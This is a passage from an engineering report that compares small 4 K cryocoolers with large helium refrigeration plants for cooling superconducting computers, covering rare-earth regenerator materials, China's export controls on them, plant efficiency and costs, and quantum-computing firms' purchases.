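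The Joule-Thomson circuit needs no rare earths, because its heat exchangers pass heat directly from the incoming gas to the returning gas and do not have to store it. Its pre-cooler is a standard 4 K model and presumably does contain them. But the helium needs pre-cooling only to between 10 and 20 K, and lead works tolerably as a regenerator in that range. A maker that lost access to rare earths could probably build a hybrid cooler without them, though it would be somewhat less efficient.

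### Capacity and electricity use

Nagai and Sasazaki compare the three types at 4.2 K, along with a prototype pre-cooled by a pulse tube. The last two columns follow from their figures.

| Sumitomo model | Type | Cooling at 4.2 K | Electricity | Specific power | Share of Carnot efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDE-418D4 | Gifford-McMahon | 2.0 W | 7.5 kW | 3,750 W/W | 1.9% |
| RP-182B2S | pulse tube | 1.5 W | 14.5 kW | 9,700 W/W | 0.7% |
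| RJT-100 | Gifford-McMahon with Joule-Thomson stage | 9.0 W | 14.1 kW | 1,570 W/W | 4.5% |
| prototype | pulse tube with Joule-Thomson stage | 9.0 W | 21.1 kW | 2,340 W/W | 3.0% |

The comparison overstates the hybrids' advantage because the plain Gifford-McMahon and pulse tube coolers also provide tens of watts of cooling for the shield, while an RJT-100 owner has to buy a separate shield cooler. If that cooler drew another 7.5 kilowatts, the specific power of the RJT-100 would rise to 2,400 W/W, which would still be the lowest of the commercial models. SHI Cryogenics Group calls the RJT-100 the highest-capacity 4 K cryocooler in the world.

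Cooling a 10-watt board would take five RDE-418D4 units, drawing 37.5 kilowatts, or seven pulse tubes, drawing about 100 kilowatts. The pulse tube figure is nearly twice the 55 kilowatts implied by Herr and Herr's ratio of 5,500 W/W. One RJT-100 would fall a watt short, but two could share the load at reduced power. According to Nagai and Sasazaki, a unit provides 56% of its full cooling at 67% of its full power, so the pair would draw about 19 kilowatts, or perhaps 26 with a shield cooler.

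The full shoebox would need 500 RDE-418D4 units drawing 3.75 megawatts, or 112 RJT-100 units drawing about 1.6 megawatts before any shield cooling. Either total is several times imec's power budget for the whole machine.

### Wear and servicing

Sumitomo sets a maintenance interval of 10,000 hours for its 4 K Gifford-McMahon coolers, about 14 months of continuous running. Nagai and Sasazaki also give 10,000 hours as the shortest maintenance interval for any part of the RJT-100 system. At that interval, a machine with 500 Gifford-McMahon coolers would need more than one service per day on average.

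The displacer's seals wear first, because they rub against the cylinder and no lubricant stays liquid at these temperatures. The valve's sliding faces and the drive motor's bearings also wear. Oil lubricates the compressor's moving parts, and a filter catches the oil vapor before the helium reaches the cold head, where oil would freeze and clog the regenerator. The filter fills up, so the owner has to replace it every few years. Pulse tubes generally go longer between services because they have no displacer seals.

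These parts are specific to the model, so most owners go back to the maker for them or exchange the worn cold head for a rebuilt one. That gives the maker some power over coolers it has already sold, but withholding parts would take time to have an effect. A worn cooler usually loses capacity over months before it fails, and an owner who expects trouble can store spare parts. Independent firms also rebuild cold heads, mostly for MRI scanners.

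### Why ordinary metals stop storing heat

A regenerator has to hold more heat than the gas flowing through it, or it warms up partway through each cycle and lets heat reach the cold end. At room temperature, almost any metal mesh can hold enough. A solid stores heat mainly in the vibrations of its atoms, but quantum mechanics lets them take up energy only in steps. When it is cold enough that the typical thermal energy is smaller than a step, most vibrations store almost no heat.

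In a cold solid, the heat capacity from vibrations follows Debye's law:

c ≈ 1,944 × (T / Θ)³ joules per mole per kelvin

The Debye temperature, Θ, is higher in stiffer materials and those with lighter atoms. Halving the temperature cuts the heat capacity to one-eighth. Copper has a Debye temperature of about 343 K, so at 4.2 K its vibrations store about 1/7,000 as much heat per degree as at room temperature. Lead is soft and has heavy atoms, so its Debye temperature is about 105 K, and its heat capacity falls only to about 1/200 of its room-temperature value. Terada and colleagues report that lead has the highest heat capacity from vibrations of any metal in this temperature range. Makers have used lead in regenerators since the 1960s.

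Even lead stores too little heat to work well at 4 K. At high pressure and low temperature, helium becomes a dense fluid, and near 4 K a cubic centimeter of it stores roughly 50 times as much heat per degree as a cubic centimeter of lead. A lead bed therefore warms almost as soon as the helium enters. Early coolers with lead regenerators typically stopped cooling well above 4 K.

### How rare earths fill the gap

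Certain magnetic materials store heat in another way. Each holmium atom in a crystal acts as a tiny magnet. When the material is cold enough, the magnets settle into an ordered pattern, and warming it scrambles them. Scrambling takes energy, so the heat capacity rises sharply around the temperature at which the order breaks down. The total effect depends on the number of directions each atomic magnet can take, 2J + 1, where J measures its angular momentum:

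S = R ln(2J + 1)

S is the most entropy that a mole of magnetic atoms can absorb, and R is the gas constant, 8.31 joules per mole per kelvin. Holmium (J = 8) gives 23.6 joules per mole per kelvin, erbium (J = 15/2) gives 23.1, and gadolinium (J = 7/2) gives 17.3. For comparison, lead's heat capacity at 4.2 K is only about 0.1 to 0.2 in the same units.

Iron atoms are fairly strong magnets too, with a value of 14.9. But in most iron compounds the atoms interact strongly with their neighbors and stay magnetically ordered up to hundreds of kelvins, so their heat capacity peaks at far too high a temperature. The electrons that make rare earths magnetic lie deeper inside the atom, where they barely affect neighboring atoms. Rare earths therefore lose their magnetic order at around 10 K or below, where lead's heat capacity is too low.

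Makers choose compounds whose heat capacity peaks at useful temperatures and pack them in layers. Lead often fills the warmer half of the second stage. A holmium-copper compound, HoCu₂, fills the colder half and stores heat well from about 10 K down to 5 K. Erbium-nickel, Er₃Ni, is an alternative. Gadolinium oxysulfide, Gd₂O₂S, peaks closest to 4 K, and adding a layer of it at the coldest end increases the cooling at 4.2 K.

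Researchers are still looking for better compounds. Shoda, Miyauchi and colleagues (2015) tested nitrides of holmium and erbium and measured slightly more cooling at 4.2 K than with HoCu₂, which they call the standard commercial material. They expected defect-free samples to add a further 25%. These nitrides would improve the cooler but would not reduce the need for rare earths, since holmium and erbium are both rare earths.

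### Who makes the beads, and how much a cooler holds

The material must be made into small, tough spheres so that helium flows through easily and the bed does not crumble. At 1.2 cycles per second, the bed goes through about 43 million pressure swings between services, and dust from broken beads would damage the seals. Okamura and Sori, in *Mechanical properties for spheres of erbium-based magnetic regenerator materials*, tested beads 0.18 to 0.25 millimeters across. They made the beads by centrifugal atomization, which flings molten metal off a spinning disk so that the droplets freeze in flight. None broke at 20 megapascals, about ten times the helium pressure in the cooler.

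Toshiba Materials, a Japanese company, is one supplier, and Terada and colleagues bought their HoCu₂ from it. Toshiba and Toshiba Materials own a US patent, *Rare earth regenerator material particle* (Yamada and Fuse, 2023), that covers beads of this kind and the cold heads that use them. Cooler makers disclose little about whose beads they buy, so it is hard to tell how many other suppliers could serve them.

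They also give little information about quantities. Terada and colleagues estimate that fitting about 100,000 MRI scanners with new coolers would take about 100 tonnes of holmium, or 1 kilogram each. A kilogram of holmium makes about 1.8 kilograms of HoCu₂, which would fill about 0.3 liters as beads. That seems like a lot for the narrow second stage of a 20-kilogram cold head. A few hundred grams is probably closer for most models.

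World production of holmium is also uncertain. The same paper gives 10 tonnes a year in its text, but one of its charts implies 100 tonnes. Even 10 tonnes would be enough for 10,000 cold heads a year at a full kilogram each. A few hundred coolers for computers would not strain supply, although replacing all the world's MRI coolers at once would.

### China's export controls on the materials

Holmium is a by-product, because miners cannot extract one rare earth without the others. Separating them can take hundreds of chemical steps. Zhou (2026), of the law firm Taylor Wessing, puts China's share of the world's rare earth refining capacity at about 90%. *China and Rare Earth Supply Chains* (Sanderson, 2026), a paper for the British defense institute RUSI, omits holmium and erbium from its table of uses because their commercial significance is so limited. Because the market is small, other countries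 have little reason to build their own separation lines for these two elements.

China has controlled exports of these metals in two rounds. The first, the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) *Announcement No.18 of 2025*, took effect on April 4, 2025 and remains in force. It requires a license for gadolinium metal, gadolinium oxide, and "gadolinium-containing compounds and their mixtures". That wording clearly includes Gd₂O₂S, though the announcement does not name it.

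The second round is MOFCOM's *商务部 海关总署公告2025年第57号* (Announcement 57), from October 9, 2025. It lists holmium-copper alloy by name, in forms that include granules and powders, so it would apply to HoCu₂ beads. It also lists holmium materials for magnetic refrigeration. The only erbium alloy it names is erbium-aluminum. Er₃Ni might count as an "erbium-containing compound", but the announcement lists alloys and compounds separately, and a customs officer could reasonably call Er₃Ni an alloy. Even if Er₃Ni is not covered, that would help a bead maker outside China little, because the announcement also covers the erbium metal and oxide needed to make it.

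| Regenerator material | Where it falls in China's controls | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gd₂O₂S | gadolinium compound, Announcement 18 | license required |
| HoCu₂ | holmium-copper alloy, Announcement 57 | suspended until January 10, 2027 |
| Er₃Ni | unclear; erbium metal and oxide are in Announcement 57 | suspended until January 10, 2027 |

Announcement 57 never took effect. It was to start on November 8, 2025, but China suspended it the day before as part of a trade truce with the United States. The suspension was due to end on November 10, 2026, but China extended it by two months while the two governments negotiated, according to Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026). Makhana Mornings' *China extends a limited export-control pause to January 10* (2026) lists Announcement 57 among the six notices in the extension.

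A broader October measure would have required foreign companies to get Chinese licenses for some goods made outside China with Chinese rare earths. The list of items, as reproduced by the law firm Pillsbury, contains no regenerator material. China suspended that measure too.

So far, licensing has mostly delayed shipments. The Chinese supplier has to apply, and its foreign customer has to document who will use the material and for what. Zhou calls the process complex and slow, and says incomplete paperwork is one of the most common causes of delay. Sanderson found that British companies' biggest problem in 2025 was late deliveries rather than a complete cut-off. But he notes that for dysprosium, another metal in the first round, China's exports of the oxide fell to zero in May 2025, the month after controls began. He expects the April controls to stay even if China and the United States reach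 a deal.

Sumitomo faces an additional obstacle because MOFCOM put it on a watch list of 20 Japanese organizations on February 24, 2026, during a dispute over Taiwan. Geopolitechs' *China sanctions 50 Japanese companies* (2026) reproduces this list and a stricter one, which together contain 40 names, not the 50 in its title. According to MOFCOM (2026), an exporter must apply for an individual license to sell dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) to a watch-listed company. The exporter must submit a risk assessment and promise that the goods will not strengthen Japan's military, and the ministry has no deadline for deciding.

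This is not a ban, and a listed company can ask to come off the list after cooperating with checks on how it uses the goods. But Jiang and Xiong (2026) warn in *MOFCOM Announces Tiered Listing of 40 Japanese Entities* that a company that breaks the rules can be moved to the stricter list, which amounts to a ban. Nothing in the announcement suggests that cryocoolers were the reason for listing Sumitomo, and Sanderson associates the company with industrial machinery and electric motors.

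For now, the watch list affects Sumitomo's regenerators only through gadolinium. If the suspension of Announcement 57 ends in January, holmium and erbium would face the same open-ended review. Sumitomo could buy its beads from a Japanese supplier that is not on the list, but the license application has to name the end user, so Sumitomo might be identified anyway.

Still, a cooler maker could protect itself cheaply by stockpiling holmium. One tonne would be enough for at least 1,000 cold heads, and probably several thousand. Beads from old coolers are also reusable in principle. Refrigeration plants have no such regenerators, so these controls would not prevent anyone from cooling a machine of 1 kilowatt or more.

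### A regenerator without rare earths

In December 2025, Terada and colleagues at Japan's National Institute for Materials Science (NIMS) and the National Institute of Technology's Oshima College reported a regenerator material made of copper, iron, aluminum and oxygen. The Japan Science and Technology Agency supported the work through a project on regenerator materials without rare earths, according to NIMS (2025).

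Iron poses a difficulty because its atomic magnets normally stay ordered far above 10 K. The researchers avoided this by using CuFeO₂, a crystal in which the iron atoms form triangles. Each atom's magnet tends to point the opposite way from its neighbors. Two magnets in a triangle can do that, but the third has one neighbor pointing up and one pointing down, so it cannot oppose both. This conflict, called spin frustration, keeps the magnets from settling into a pattern until the crystal is much colder. The interactions in CuFeO₂ correspond to a temperature of about 95 K, yet order appears only at 14 K, with a second change at 11 K.

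Pure crystals of CuFeO₂ store more heat than HoCu₂ between 9 and 14 K, but mostly in sharp peaks, and a regenerator has to store heat over a wide range of temperatures. Using many small crystals and replacing 2% of the iron with aluminum smoothed out the peaks and nearly doubled the heat capacity at 4.2 K.

For the cooling test, the team crushed the material into grains of 0.2 to 0.5 millimeters and packed them into the colder half of the second stage of a Sumitomo RDK-101D, with lead in the warmer half. They applied heat with electric heaters and recorded the temperature. They repeated the test with HoCu₂ in the colder half, and again with lead in both halves.

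At 10 K, the new material and HoCu₂ each gave about 1.7 watts of cooling, compared with 1.0 watt for lead alone. The best version reached a minimum of 3.13 K and removed 0.117 watts at 4.2 K. The researchers compared that last result with the cooler's rating of 0.1 watts rather than with a figure for HoCu₂. The rating is a low standard, since every unit the maker ships should meet it. With a larger compressor, the same cold head is rated at 0.16 to 0.2 watts. The evidence that the new material matches HoCu₂ is therefore good at 10 K but much weaker at 4.2 K, where a superconducting computer would need the cooling.

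According to the paper, this is because the material's heat capacity drops considerably below 5 K. Terada and colleagues propose adding a layer of another frustrated magnet whose heat capacity peaks near 4.2 K, but they have not yet found one. The established material for that layer is Gd₂O₂S, and gadolinium is the only one of the three metals that already needs a Chinese license.

The shape and size of the grains also need work. The grains filled only 55% of the available space, and the team expects to reach about 65% by making them round, which should improve the cooling. The best grain size is still unknown. The published test used a 0.1-watt cooler, so someone has to repeat it in a 1 to 2-watt model and show that the grains survive tens of millions of pressure swings without turning to dust.

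The new material responds very weakly to a magnetic field, which could make it attractive for superconducting computers even if rare earths stay easy to buy. HoCu₂ becomes strongly magnetic in a field, and in a Gifford-McMahon cooler it moves up and down with the displacer. Terada and colleagues present the new material's weak response as an advantage for MRI scanners, where a moving magnetic bed causes noise in the image. Stray flux is also a problem for superconducting logic, so a less magnetic regenerator might let designers use less shielding.

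## How large helium refrigeration plants work

Cooling a 10-kilowatt machine with Sumitomo's 2-watt coolers would take 5,000 of them, drawing 37.5 megawatts. One refrigeration plant could cool it with about 2.5 to 3 megawatts. Like the small coolers, a plant compresses helium at room temperature and expands it at the cold end, but the gas flows steadily around a loop instead of back and forth. The incoming warm gas can therefore pass its heat directly to the outgoing cold gas, without a regenerator.

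The best-documented plants belong to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Eight of them, each with a capacity equivalent to 18 kilowatts at 4.5 K, cool the superconducting magnets of its 27-kilometer Large Hadron Collider (LHC). Air Liquide, a French industrial gas company, built four and Linde built the other four, according to Bradu's *LHC refrigerators at 4.5K*.

### Around the loop

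Helium reaches the compressors at room temperature and roughly atmospheric pressure. In an LHC plant, five screw compressors raise 1.6 kilograms of helium per second to 19 bar, about 19 times atmospheric pressure. Each has two meshing rotors that trap the gas and squeeze it into a smaller space. Without cooling, helium compressed this much would reach about 700 °C, so the compressors inject oil, which absorbs most of the heat and seals the gaps around the rotors.

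Keeping the gas cool also saves work. The least power that can compress a flow of gas at constant temperature is:

W = ṁ R T ln(p_high / p_low)

Here ṁ is the mass flow, R is 2,077 joules per kilogram per kelvin for helium, and T is the temperature. For the LHC plant this comes to 2.9 megawatts. Claudet's *LHC Cryogenics design and operation* reports that the plant draws 4.2 megawatts. The Carnot limit for 18 kilowatts at 4.5 K is 1.2 megawatts. So the compressors waste at least 1.3 megawatts, and the rest of the plant wastes up to 1.7. The compressors probably waste more than 1.3 megawatts, because some of the helium usually returns to them at an intermediate pressure and takes less work to compress.

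The plant must then remove the oil from the helium. Lebrun (2026), in *Cryogenics and the use of superfluid helium in high-energy particle accelerators*, writes that CERN once used dry piston compressors to keep its helium pure. Screw compressors cost much less to buy and maintain, but they became practical only when engineers learned to reduce the oil to a fraction of one part per million. Three filters in a row merge the oil mist into drops, and a bed of charcoal catches the remaining vapor. Fermilab, a particle physics laboratory near Chicago, used this system on its Tevatron collider in the 1980s, and the system soon became the world standard.

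The clean gas enters the cold box, a vacuum-insulated vessel that weighs 60 tonnes at the LHC. Inside are heat exchangers made of thin aluminum plates and fins, with incoming and returning helium in alternate channels. The returning gas cannot cool the incoming gas all the way by itself, since it has already absorbed the heat of the load, so the plant diverts part of the flow through turbines. There the gas pushes a small wheel around and loses energy. In an ideal turbine, the temperatures before and after are related by:

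T_out / T_in = (p_out / p_in)^0.4

In an ideal turbine, expanding helium from 19 bar to 1 bar would cool it from 60 K to about 18 K. Real turbines cool it less. Each LHC plant has ten turbines working at different temperatures. They spin at up to 140,000 revolutions per minute, according to CERN Courier's *The challenge of keeping cool* (2013). They are supported by a film of helium instead of oil, which would freeze.

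At the coldest point, the remaining high-pressure helium expands through a valve, and the Joule-Thomson effect turns part of it into liquid. A turbine can replace the valve and extract more heat if its wheel can tolerate droplets. Air Liquide's LHC plants use such a turbine, according to *Two large 18 kW (equivalent capacity of 4.5 K) helium refrigerators*.

Liquid helium can cool a machine by boiling in a bath at 4.5 K, where each gram absorbs about 19 joules. The plant can instead push helium through pipes at a pressure high enough to prevent boiling. An LHC plant supplies up to 240 grams per second this way, at 3 bar. In both cases the cold helium goes back through the heat exchangers, cools the incoming gas, and returns to the compressors at room temperature.

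A computer that let its helium vapor warm up before returning it to the plant would use more than six times as much of the plant's capacity as one that returned it cold. *Economics of large helium cryogenic systems* (Claudet, Gayet and colleagues, 1999) equates producing 1 gram of liquid per second from warm gas with about 125 watts of refrigeration. Boiling helium at that rate removes only about 19 watts from the load.

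### Impure gas and stopped turbines

Water, air and oil all freeze somewhere in the cold box. The deposits narrow the channels of the heat exchangers, so less helium gets through and it exchanges less heat. The plant loses capacity over days or weeks, until the operators have to warm the blocked section and flush it out. A loose grain of ice can wreck a turbine wheel or its bearing instantly.

Plants therefore include beds of adsorbent that trap air and other impurities as the gas cools. CERN required its LHC plants to run continuously with 50 parts per million of air and water in the gas, according to Claudet's *Power refrigeration at 4.5K & 1.8K for the LHC* (2007). In a flow of 1.6 kilograms per second, 50 parts per million of air is about 50 kilograms a day, so the plants could keep running with quite a serious leak. They tolerate less oil, and even one part per million by weight would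 carry about 140 grams a day into the cold box.

If a turbine stops, the gas at that point in the cold box is no longer cold enough, and everything downstream starts to warm. Less liquid forms, and the computer has to rely on stored liquid. A 10-kilowatt load boils about 16,000 liters an hour, so a 10,000-liter tank would last less than 40 minutes. But most of the heat in a large superconducting computer comes from switching, so the operator could make the supply last longer by pausing the calculations.

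Turbines rarely fail. Air Liquide's *HELIAL refrigerators* (2026), a catalog of its smaller plants, advertises an average of 150,000 running hours between failures, or 17 years. At that rate, a plant with ten turbines would have a failure about every 20 months.

Power cuts and cooling-water problems are more common. Short stops in the LHC's cooling fell from 140 a year at first to 81 later, and about half of the improvement in handling such failures came from making the compressors and water stations more tolerant of electrical glitches. By 2012, each of the eight sections was available more than 99.3% of the time, according to CERN Courier. That still allows up to about 60 hours of downtime a year per section, more than most data centers would accept. CERN doubled critical components but did not buy complete backup plants, which a data center might need.

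According to Claudet, the LHC takes up to a day to recover from a power failure when one plant is cooling two sections. A computer should recover faster because it has far less metal to cool back down than the LHC, which has thousands of tonnes of magnets.

### Why bigger plants use less electricity per watt

Efficiency improves steadily with size. The last column below compares each figure with the Carnot limit at 4.5 K.

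| Plant | Capacity at 4.5 K | Specific power | Share of Carnot efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Liquide HELIAL, smallest | 100 W | 450 W/W | 15% |
| Air Liquide HELIAL, mid-range | 600 W | 350 W/W | 19% |
| Air Liquide HELIAL, largest | 1 kW | 315 W/W | 21% |
| HERA collider, Hamburg | 6.8 kW, plus other cooling | 280 W/W | 23% |
| LHC | 18 kW equivalent | 220–235 W/W | 28–30% |

The HELIAL values are calculated from the catalog's figures for cooling and electricity. Precooling with liquid nitrogen can raise a HELIAL plant's capacity, but the catalog does not specify whether its figures assume this. If they do, they leave out the electricity used elsewhere to make the nitrogen.

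CERN's figures come from acceptance tests, but the 18 kilowatts at 4.5 K is a calculated equivalent. Each LHC plant provides 33 kilowatts of cooling between 50 and 75 K, 23 kilowatts between 4.6 and 20 K, and 41 grams of liquid helium per second. Engineers convert these into the amount of cooling at 4.5 K that would require the same minimum work. Claudet and colleagues acknowledge the weakness of this conversion. A plant that provided all its cooling at 4.5 K might be slightly more or less efficient, and a 10-kilowatt plant would be smaller than CERN's, so 250 to 300 W/W is a reasonable range for a computer.

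Large plants have an advantage partly because of geometry. If a cold box doubles in every dimension, its volume grows eightfold but its surface only fourfold, so less heat leaks in per watt of cooling. The gaps around turbine wheels and compressor rotors cannot shrink in proportion to the machine, so a larger share of the gas leaks through them in small machines. Small turbines also have to spin faster, up to 300,000 revolutions per minute in the HELIAL range.

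Large plants can also justify more turbines and heat exchangers. Whenever heat Q crosses a temperature difference ΔT at temperature T, the plant loses an amount of work equal to:

W_lost ≈ T₀ × Q × ΔT / T²

For the same heat transferred, a 1 K difference between the two gas streams in a heat exchanger wastes 900 times as much work at 10 K as at 300 K. Extra turbines let designers keep the streams close in temperature at every stage of cooling. The HERA plants, with seven turbines and 14 heat exchangers each, set an efficiency record this way. Claudet and colleagues attribute CERN's further gains mostly to how the components are arranged, and much less to better components.

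CERN's contracts encouraged efficiency. CERN compared bids by adding the purchase price to the cost of ten years of electricity, then measured the finished plants' performance and adjusted the final payment accordingly. The builders responded with designs that were both more efficient and cheaper to build, which surprised people who had expected efficiency to raise the construction cost. A more efficient plant circulates less helium for the same cooling, so its heat exchangers, cold box and compressors can all be smaller.

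These efficiencies apply near full load. When the LHC needed less cooling than its designers had allowed for, CERN shut down two of the eight plants and had neighboring plants cool two sections each, which saved 8 megawatts. A data center that installed one large plant and then filled up slowly would waste electricity while it filled.

### Prices and delivery times

In 1999, Claudet and colleagues fitted a formula to the prices CERN had paid. Bradu, Delikaris and colleagues, in *Large-scale helium refrigeration cryogenic systems costing for superconducting particle accelerators*, updated it to 2023 prices:

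Price in million Swiss francs ≈ 3.8 × (capacity in kW at 4.5 K)^0.6

Doubling a plant's capacity raises its price by only about half. A 1-kilowatt plant costs 3.8 million francs and a 10-kilowatt plant about 15 million. Operation, maintenance and lost helium add about 3% of the purchase price per year. That figure almost certainly excludes electricity, since drawing 2.5 megawatts continuously would cost about 1.3 million francs a year even at the low price of 60 francs per megawatt-hour that CERN used in the 1990s.

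Herr and Herr price imec's 1-kilowatt refrigerator at $2 million, about half what the formula gives. A US formula by Green, in *The Cost of Helium Refrigerators and Coolers for Superconducting Devices*, also gives a higher price, $2.6 million in 2007 dollars. An engineer noted in Cold Facts' *Estimating cost for components of a helium plant* that this price covers little beyond the compressors, heat exchangers and turbines.

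The formula's prices can also be checked against ITER, the international fusion experiment in southern France. Its three helium plants together provide 75 kilowatts at 4.5 K, and a separate nitrogen system provides 1,300 kilowatts at 80 K, according to Fusion for Energy's *The Cryoplant Buildings stand ready to cool ITER*. Cooling Post's *Refrigeration vital to fusion project* reported that Air Liquide won the contract for the helium plants in December 2012 for €83 million. That was about 100 million francs at the time. For three 25-kilowatt plants, the formula gives only 78 million francs, in 2023 prices. Bradu and colleagues report excellent agreement with ITER's costs, so the contract may have covered more than the formula does. A buyer should probably still treat the formula's price as a minimum.

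According to the trade magazine Cold Facts, the ITER plants use 18 screw compressors from Japan, 12 turbines and the heat exchangers from France, and three cold boxes, each 21 meters long and weighing about 135 tons. Each plant has four turbines, compared with ten in each LHC plant. The difference is probably due to ITER's nitrogen system, which precools the helium to about 80 K and replaces the warmest turbines. The LHC plants use nitrogen only for the initial cooldown.

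The ITER plants took more than a decade to deliver. They were still in their first tests in May 2025, according to *ITER LHe plants first tests results* (2025), and Air Liquide finished commissioning the helium and nitrogen systems in 2025 and 2026. The plant has since helped to cool a 330-tonne magnet coil to 4 K in 12 days, according to Magnetics Magazine's *World’s Largest Superconducting Magnet Test Facility Now Operational at ITER*. Much of the delay came from ITER's buildings and reactor, which ran years late, so a commercial customer should get a plant much sooner, although one of this size still has to be built to order.

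### Where plants overtake small coolers

The comparison uses the figures for Sumitomo's coolers and for the plants above. The hybrid column is for the 9-watt RJT-100 and excludes any separate shield cooler.

| Cold load | Gifford-McMahon coolers, 2 W each | Pulse tubes, 1.5 W each | Hybrids, 9 W each | One plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 W | 5 units, 37.5 kW | 7 units, 100 kW | 2 units, 28 kW (about 19 kW at reduced power) | up to 45 kW (100 W model) |
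| 100 W | 50 units, 375 kW | 67 units, 970 kW | 12 units, 170 kW | 45 kW |
| 1 kW | 500 units, 3.75 MW | 667 units, 9.7 MW | 112 units, 1.6 MW | 315 kW |
| 10 kW | 5,000 units, 37.5 MW | 6,667 units, 97 MW | 1,112 units, 15.7 MW | 2.5–3 MW |

Small coolers are impractical for supplying 10 kilowatts of cooling at 4 K, which would take 5,000 of them. That is about an eighth of all the 4 K Gifford-McMahon coolers sold up to 2015, which *2020 Review of Refrigeration Methods* (2020) puts at more than 40,000. Technicians would have to service about 12 a day. To match the price of a plant, each cooler would have to cost 3,000 francs, but new ones generally cost tens of thousands. The coolers would also provide 250 kilowatts of cooling at 50 K, which might be useful for memory, but a separate refrigerator could supply that using a few megawatts of power.

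A plant also needs far less electricity than cryocoolers to provide 1 kilowatt of cooling. Air Liquide's largest standard model would use 315 kilowatts, close to the 325 that Herr and Herr assumed. If imec bought a similar plant, about 185 kilowatts of its 500-kilowatt budget would be left for the rest of the machine.

Small coolers are the better choice for a 10-watt load. The smallest HELIAL plant draws 45 kilowatts at full power. Two hybrid coolers draw 28 kilowatts at full power, or about 19 when turned down to share a 10-watt load, and a shield cooler would add about 7. If one hybrid failed, the other could keep most of the machine cold.

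Above a heat load of about 30 watts, a 100-watt plant uses less electricity than small coolers would, even when most of its capacity is idle. The 45 kilowatts that run the plant would run enough Gifford-McMahon coolers to remove 12 watts, or enough hybrids to remove 29.

The crossover in purchase price is higher and harder to estimate. CERN's formula gives about 950,000 francs for a 100-watt plant, though it was meant for much larger plants. The same money would buy 50 Gifford-McMahon coolers at 19,000 francs each or 12 hybrids at 79,000, and those unit prices are probably close to the actual ones. Small coolers also need no compressor hall or specialist operators. Most buyers would therefore switch to a plant somewhere between 50 and 100 watts. Sumitomo's range ends at 9 watts and Air Liquide's standard range starts at 100, so a customer who needs a capacity in between would have to combine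 several hybrids or run a plant below its capacity.

### What quantum-computing companies are buying

Nobody has ordered a refrigerator for a data-center-scale superconducting digital computer, but some quantum-computing companies are now large enough to face the choice of refrigerator. The closest case is PsiQuantum's light-based machine, which needs kilowatts of cooling at a few kelvins but no dilution refrigerators, because its superconducting photon detectors work at liquid-helium temperatures.

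PsiQuantum started with an existing helium plant at SLAC. In 2023 it hired the Italian company Criotec Impianti to connect its equipment to the plant, according to Roveta (2025), in *Quantum computer cryogenic cooling system*. Criotec supplied about 70 meters of insulated pipe and a valve box that feeds one test cryostat and has room to feed more later. This let PsiQuantum test plant cooling without buying compressors or a cold box.

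PsiQuantum then ordered its own plant for Brisbane. Linde Engineering (2025) announced the contract on May 8, 2025, without a price or delivery date. The plant will cool tens of thousands of chips in networked cabinets, and PsiQuantum says Linde will build and test it before installing it on site. Decker and colleagues give its capacity as 36 kilowatts. At that capacity it should draw about 8 to 9 megawatts and, by CERN's formula, cost a little over 30 million francs. InnovationAus' *PsiQuantum inks deal for 'critical' local cooling tech* expected installation "later this decade" and reported trouble with planning approval for the site. Even a company in a hurry therefore faces a wait of years, though the refrigerator is only one possible cause.

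Fermilab is working on central plants for superconducting qubits, which also need dilution refrigerators. *Large-Scale Cryogenics*, from Fermilab's SQMS quantum research center, describes the center's plans to develop these plants for quantum data centers with the refrigerator makers Bluefors and Maybell. A central plant would replace the pulse tubes that precool each dilution refrigerator. The center has two existing plants to test with, of 500 and 625 watts, one of which used to serve a particle detector. This is still development work, so it is weaker evidence than PsiQuantum's order. Chicago Quantum Exchange's *Staying cool* reports that Fermilab is also contributing expertise to facilities at a quantum technology park in Illinois.

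IBM has instead chosen a modular design. In August 2026 it presented box-shaped cryogenic cells that stand side by side, each with its own vacuum chamber and cooling hardware, and it has already run two of them coupled together. It plans to use the design on the way to Starling, a large error-corrected quantum computer due in 2029. Bluefors is also selling a modular system, with its first multi-module delivery due in late 2026, according to The Quantum Insider's *Bluefors Launches Modular Cryogenic Platform for Scalable Quantum Systems*. Modules let a company expand in small steps and upgrade one cell at a time. They suit qubits, which release so little heat that each cell needs only modest cooling at 4 K.

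Superconducting logic is more like PsiQuantum's machine. Five hundred cold heads would not fit around imec's stack, but a single pipe could carry the 27 liters of liquid helium that the stack would boil each minute.

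## Who makes the coolers and refrigeration plants

One Japanese company probably makes most of the world's small 4 K coolers, and two European companies build most of the large plants. Factories make thousands of small coolers, mainly for hospital scanners, so a company that wanted a few hundred for computers would be a minor customer. Large plants are custom engineering projects, and customers worldwide probably order only one or two a year above 10 kilowatts. A computing company that wanted several at once could become the biggest customer for them.

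### Makers of small coolers

Sumitomo's cooler business belongs to a much larger industrial group. Sumitomo Heavy Industries' *有価証券報告書* (2026), its annual securities report, gives group sales of 1,067 billion yen (about $7 billion) for 2025, from products that include excavators, gearboxes and plastic-molding machines. The parent company makes the coolers itself. *Industrial cooling solutions by Sumitomo* (Euler, 2021) describes Japan as the center for research and manufacturing and the Philippines as the center for low-cost manufacturing. The main cryogenics factory is in Tokyo.

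Sumitomo also makes cryogenic and vacuum equipment in San Jose, California. It opened a research center there in May 2026 (Carroll, 2026, *Sumitomo Heavy Industries Opens Semiconductor Research And Development Centre In California*). The center works on chip-making equipment and robotics, so we can infer little from it about future output of 4 K coolers.

The company is still improving its range. Cold Facts' *SHI Cryogenics Group* describes a 1.25-watt Gifford-McMahon model that fits in the same space and uses the same power as the older 1-watt model. For the top of the range, *Expansion of the line-up of high capacity 4 K GM-JT cryocooler system* (Iino and Ikeda, 2025) reports work on hybrid coolers that vibrate less and cool down faster, intended for particle accelerators. Some newer accelerators use niobium-tin cavities that work at about 4 K, and a small one could run on a few hybrids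 instead of a helium plant. Its builders would need nearly the same kind of cooling as someone building a 10-watt computer.

The Finnish company Bluefors is best known for dilution refrigerators. It used to buy many of the pulse tubes that precool them from Cryomech, a company in Syracuse, New York. Cryomech mainly makes pulse tubes, including a 2-watt model that many dilution refrigerators use. Bluefors (2023) announced on March 28, 2023 that it had completed its purchase of Cryomech. CNYBJ, a business newspaper in central New York, reported that Cryomech had 175 employees there and that the combined company would have close to 600.

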